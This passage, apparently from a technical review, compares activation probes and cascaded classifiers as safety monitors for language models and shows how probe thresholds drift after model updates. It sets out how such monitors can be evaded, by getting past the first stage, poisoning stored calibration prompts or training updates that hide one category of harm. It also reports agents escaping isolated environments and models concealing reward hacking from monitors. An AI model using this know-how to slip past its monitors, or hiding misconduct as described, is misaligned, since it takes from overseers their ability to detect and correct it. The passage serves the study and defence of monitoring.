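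In Anthropic's tests, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer were the best first stages. They reduced the compute used by the full-size classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The probe was the better choice when total compute had to stay below 5%. Some combinations did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms.

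The first stage also limits how much the monitor can catch. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful requests to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the monitor catches 85.5% of all harmful requests. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the first stage also avoids the second. Good results on a fixed set of attacks may therefore overstate the security of a two-stage monitor.

McKenzie and colleagues instead used a text guard to check the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the guard, checking 40% of the cases was as accurate as checking all of them and reduced the computation by a factor of 2.5. No combination did better than their strongest guard, the prompted 70B model.

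This way of selecting cases suits their test data because half of it was high-stakes, which put the median score near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, the median request is plainly harmless, and the uncertain cases have much higher scores. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in deployment and suggest that a first stage could work at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. The 8B guard from the earlier example, used as the second stage, would then take 2.3% to 4.6% as much arithmetic as the protected model.

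### Probes that do more work on difficult cases

The same idea can work within a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how the numbers in an activation interact:

score = σ(w·h + b + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·h)³ + …)

Here h is the mean activation over the prompt, each sum has 64 terms, and the vectors u and v and the weights λ and μ are learned. The researchers went up to the fifth power. They trained the linear probe first, then added one power at a time without changing the earlier terms, so the probe works at whichever power the operator stops. An operator can use the same number of terms for every prompt or let the probe stop early. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the probe stops after the linear part if a prompt scores 0.03, but goes on to the squared terms if it scores 0.4.

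On Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and an F1 of 0.869 on WildGuardMix, while the full polynomial has about 1.38 million parameters and an F1 of 0.885. A conventional neural network of the same size as the polynomial scored 0.882, so most of the improvement comes from the probe's larger size. Oldfield and colleagues estimate computation by the number of parameters used per prompt. Stopping the polynomial early often kept its full accuracy while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

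Early stopping saves little computation in absolute terms, because the full polynomial takes only about 3 million operations per prompt, while a 27B model uses 54 billion per token. An operator could run all the terms on every prompt.

The full polynomial's greater accuracy may save more computation. When the researchers applied the probes to ToxicChat without retraining, the linear probe detected 78.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 12.5% of harmless ones, while the full polynomial detected 82.2% and flagged 8.0%. If flagged prompts went to a second stage as large as the protected model, the polynomial would save 4.5% of that model's computation.

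### When a separate small reader makes economic sense

An operator who can use the protected model's activations will rarely save computation by running a separate reader. If the operator lacks that access, the reader should be compared with other separate guards, and its small size is an advantage.

Customers of a closed model have to choose between readers and text guards. They can also combine two readers. For a 70B protected model, a 1B reader that passes 5% of harmless requests to an 8B reader would use about 2% of the protected model's arithmetic (1.4% + 0.05 × 11.4%). An operator has to weigh the computation saved against the detection lost by using a smaller reader.

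A single reader can also guard several models. Probing each model's own activations would use less computation, but each model would need its own training run, threshold and tests. The percentage of computation the reader adds depends on which models handle the traffic. If a 70B model answers 10% of requests, an 8B model answers the rest, and the texts are similar in length, the average request uses 14.2 billion parameters. A 1B reader adds 7% to the computation, and an 8B reader adds 56%.

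In other cases, the operator controls the model but the serving software returns only text. Ant Group had to adapt two widely used serving systems, SGLang and vLLM, to run its probe alongside the model. An operator can instead save activations for a separate program, but this produces a lot of data. For a 2,500-token conversation, one layer of a 70B Llama yields about 41 megabytes at 16-bit precision, and all 80 layers yield 3.3 gigabytes. A small team may find it easier to pay to run a 1B reader than to maintain modified software.

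At low volumes, the reader's share of the cost may exceed its share of the computation, because the operator pays for its hardware even when no requests arrive. The reader is cheapest when it fits into spare memory on machines the operator already runs, or when it handles enough traffic to keep a separate machine busy.

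## Probes in deployed systems, and what happens when the model is updated

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described monitors that include probes, and each probe uses the activations of the model it monitors. None of the three is known to guard a large model with a smaller model's activations, although a company could do this without publishing it. Anthropic came close with its earlier Claude 3.5 Haiku filter, but it used Haiku as a text guard. Zenity's guard uses the activations of a separate Llama-3.1-8B, but Zenity Labs recommends it only as one stage of a larger system.

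This is weak evidence against reading guards. The three developers control their own models, so probing them takes almost no extra resources, and they have little reason to run a second model just for its activations. The operators who would need a reading guard are mostly customers of such companies, and they are less likely to publish technical reports.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

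Kramár and colleagues developed their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use one layer near the middle of the model and process only the user's input, not the reply. Requests for help with an attack closely resemble questions about defending a network, so a probe can easily flag harmless questions.

Existing probe designs failed on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on long inputs took over ten times the resources for similar results. The probes therefore had to work on inputs longer than any they were trained on.

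The attention probe, one of the existing designs, computes a value and a weight for each token, and its score is the weighted average of the values. A token with attention score a gets a weight proportional to exp(a). Suppose one harmful token has a = 5 and a value of 4, while every harmless token has a = 0 and a value of −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the harmful token has 148 times the weight of each harmless token, and the average is 2.0. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful one, and the average falls to −0.9. The attention probe also made the opposite mistake, flagging too many harmless long inputs.

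Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum in a design they call MultiMax:

score = Σ over heads of (highest value of any token under that head)

Each head is a separate set of learned weights that detects its own kind of evidence. In the example, a single head would give 4 at both lengths. With a maximum, every extra harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. A second new design reduces this risk by taking a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest of those averages. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that automatically searches for better programs, to modify the attention probe's code, and it found a design that beat the baselines.

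The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro prompted to judge the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They were more accurate than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so an operator of Gemini would gain nothing by using Flash Lite as a text guard instead of the probe. The comparison didn't include a probe on Flash Lite's own activations, which might be more accurate than its prompted judgment.

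Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. The system accepts requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest, 8% in this comparison, to Flash. One version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. The error is a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

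The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Jailbreaks and long conversations also remain partly unsolved problems. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed, so the figures describe research versions and may not match the performance of the deployed probes.

### Anthropic's probes

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also starts with a probe on the protected model and sends suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. Its two main differences from the Gemini probes are that its probe uses the activations of all layers instead of one, and that its monitor judges the request and the reply together. Judging the reply helps when an attacker hides the purpose of a request, because the reply may still contain the harmful information.

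The target is also different. Anthropic looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which has fewer harmless look-alikes in everyday traffic than cybersecurity does. That may partly explain how the system could flag so little real traffic and still do well against people trying to break it. The two companies' results are therefore a poor basis for choosing between one layer and all layers.

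### OpenAI's first monitoring layer

OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or unauthorized actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a reviewer model, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation for the most sensitive work. A human responder can follow these layers.

The probes look for patterns in the monitored model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect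 kinds of misbehaviour it does not yet know about.

The random sample limits the harm from a blind spot in the probes. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 pieces of activity and the probes miss them all. If OpenAI samples each piece independently with a 5% probability, there is still a 64% chance that at least one reaches the reviewer (1 − 0.95²⁰). OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in it, all the unflagged activity together would contain about 60.

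OpenAI does not rely on the probes for some of its most sensitive work. NDTV Profit reports that reinforcement learning runs on the most capable models and internal use of the coding agent Codex go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer is a separate model that judges text, so the first check on this traffic does not use activations. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and Diario TI adds that it gets the same context the agent had when it acted.

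Two results suggest that the whole system works, but neither measures the probes separately. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already knew about, and no independent group has published a check. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during a live training run. If such training runs already skipped the probes at the time, the probes played no part in the detection.

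### Probes for reward hacking, and open models

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. The probes again depend on the activations of the misbehaving model. According to the summary in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Goodfire's researchers trained the probes on synthetic examples, and the probes also worked in test environments that were absent from the training data. Goodfire claims that the probes can work in real time and at scale.

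Operators can probe models they did not develop. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, offers Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose developer, Moonshot AI, has released the weights. A host like Baseten can record the model's activations and train a probe on them, so a model's size alone does not make a reading guard necessary.

A small reader would add proportionally less computation to Kimi K3 than to most models, but more than K3's total size suggests, because K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. That implies at least 50 billion active parameters per token, so an 8B reader would add up to 16% to the arithmetic, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

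### Probes that keep their ranking after an update

An own-model probe depends on the weights of the model it was trained on. When a developer replaces the model with a new version, the same text produces different activations, but the probe and its threshold stay the same. Someone then has to check whether the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.

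The ranking can survive large changes to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests probes from four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on successors of those models. The successors were chat models and reasoning models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. When a probe moved to a successor, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.027 on XSTest, the prompt set used for training, and from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053 on an independent set.

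The angle by which distillation turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts did not predict the change in accuracy, so a developer can't use that angle alone to decide whether to keep a probe. If the turn had been the only change, the old probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the distilled models, but it kept 88% to 98%. Directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to the representation of harm.

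A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the probe was good in the first place. On XSTest, where safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On the independent prompts, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged many harmless prompts that sound harmful. This problem comes from the prompts, and a guard that reads the text could have it too if trained on the same data.

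Other updates do more damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study by Duan, who tested probes after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Fine-tuning often left the probe stale, meaning that its AUROC had dropped further than Duan's criteria allowed. The probe was stale and needed repair in 111 of 216 targeted cases. Because Duan selected the cases, that share is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary update makes a probe stale.

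### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises or lowers all of them equally. But a fixed threshold doesn't move with the scores, so harmless prompts can cross it if the scores rise. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1%.

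| Effect of the update on all scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Raised by 0.5 | 3.4% | 98% | 0.998 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 0.2% | 88% | 0.998 |

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens. They trained linear probes on language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a public successor. They covered 16 updates, including new versions of released models and further training such as chat tuning. They tested two of these updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. They counted a threshold as failed if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

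The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases. In the other nine, where the updates were chosen by a rule fixed in advance, it doubled in two and halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations assuming a normal distribution. Yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

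These results do not give a typical failure rate. The two groups differ in both the kind of update and the input format, so the gap between eight failures and three can't be attributed to either difference alone. Shire and Kim also mention an anonymous study of two other models, which found that further updates moved the threshold less for a chat-tuned model than for a base model. When they fine-tuned one model themselves on equal amounts of different data, safety training changed the false positive rate more than general training did.

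The ranking and the false positive rate can also diverge in the other direction. After the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two of its earlier value. Das and Fioretto, whom Shire and Kim cite, had found lower test accuracy at most layers when they moved probes between the same two models.

### Checking and repairing a threshold

A developer can detect most of these failures without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold. After an update, the developer runs these prompts through the new model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate how many harmless prompts now score above the threshold.

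Shire and Kim tested this check on probes at many layers in the first group of updates. It caught 91.8% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and passed 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the failures. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught more failures than the check did, but passed only 54.3% of the harmless cases.

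To repair the threshold, the developer resets it to the score that 1% of the stored prompts exceed on the new model. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. According to the anonymous study, this repair works only if the harmless prompts come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold.

Converting the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates is less reliable. Duan fitted such maps on unlabelled text and repaired all 111 stale probes, but counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim fitted the map by linear regression, it preserved the probe's ranking of inputs, but the false positive rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, the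 rate was off by that much in 13 of the 27. A developer who uses a learned map to transfer a probe from a small model to a large one should expect the same problem and set a new threshold on the large model.

Stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high, those ten take the top places and raise the threshold above almost all other scores. In Shire and Kim's test, replacing 1% of the set in this way meant the monitor caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

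An attacker who controls the update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harm but otherwise kept the model's behaviour close to that of a normal update. For one of the three categories they targeted, this reduced detection in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimate from harmless prompts. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from every category did reveal the attack, but Shire and Kim added that test only after seeing the results.

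A model can also learn to evade a monitor during training, without an attacker. If a developer lowers the model's reward whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide its misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while concealing this in their written reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. A model trained against a reading guard's score could likewise learn to write text that the guard passes.

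### Anchored probes after fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning that mainly rotates the activations should do little harm to an anchored probe if the developer runs the anchors through the updated model. Bakker and Louizos tested this on Qwen2.5 models after quantization, LoRA fine-tuning, and a combination of the two. Anchored probes that combine all layers kept their AUROC better than ordinary probes.

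The angles do not protect against an update that adds the same vector to all activations. Such an update changes the angles, though it leaves an ordinary linear probe's ranking intact. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are about 37 degrees apart.

The comparison also uses AUROC, which can reveal very little about a threshold, as Shire and Kim's results show. An anchored probe may need a new threshold after an update, just as an ordinary one may. If a developer already has harmless prompts to run through the new model, resetting an ordinary probe's threshold is simpler than adopting anchors, unless the probe's ranking has also deteriorated.

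### Maintaining a separate reader

A reading guard avoids this kind of failure for requests. If the reader and the text don't change, the scores stay the same even when the protected model is updated. The operator doesn't need to know about the update, which is useful to customers of a closed model whose supplier may replace it without notice. A text guard has the same advantage.

Requests may still change after an update. A new model that accepts longer documents will attract longer requests, and both the early Gemini probes and the kNNGuard readers did badly on long inputs. Attackers will also look for new disguises that work on the new model. An operator should therefore sample recent traffic from time to time, even if the reader has not changed.

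An update affects a guard that reads answers more, because the new model writes differently. The detectors of Obeso and colleagues lost some accuracy on other models' text, and they did worse on text from larger models. A guard could therefore become less accurate as the protected model improves, even if its reader and probe stay the same. Harmless answers may also score higher or lower than before, so the threshold can fail in the way that Shire and Kim describe. The operator can reset the threshold with answers from the new model, after checking that they are harmless.

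Scores can also stay stable when the protected model changes. Shire and Kim mention a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUROC, but this did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused them. A reader that processes only the request is even more limited, because its scores cannot reflect the update at all. The operator has to test the new model's refusals separately.

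The operator will eventually want a newer reader. Wu and Wei's results suggest that a newer reader can help as much as a much larger one. Replacing the reader means training a new probe and setting a new threshold, but the operator can choose when to switch and run both readers side by side first. Until the switch, the current reader's weights, input template and numerical precision should stay fixed.

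Using a smaller model as the reader saves little maintenance for a company that develops its own large model, because the company knows when an update is coming and can run a stored set of prompts through the new version before releasing it. If the labels depend only on the text, it can also refit the probe on the same examples. Refitting takes more work when the labels describe the large model's own behaviour, such as whether an answer is wrong or deceptive, because someone must label new answers from the updated version.
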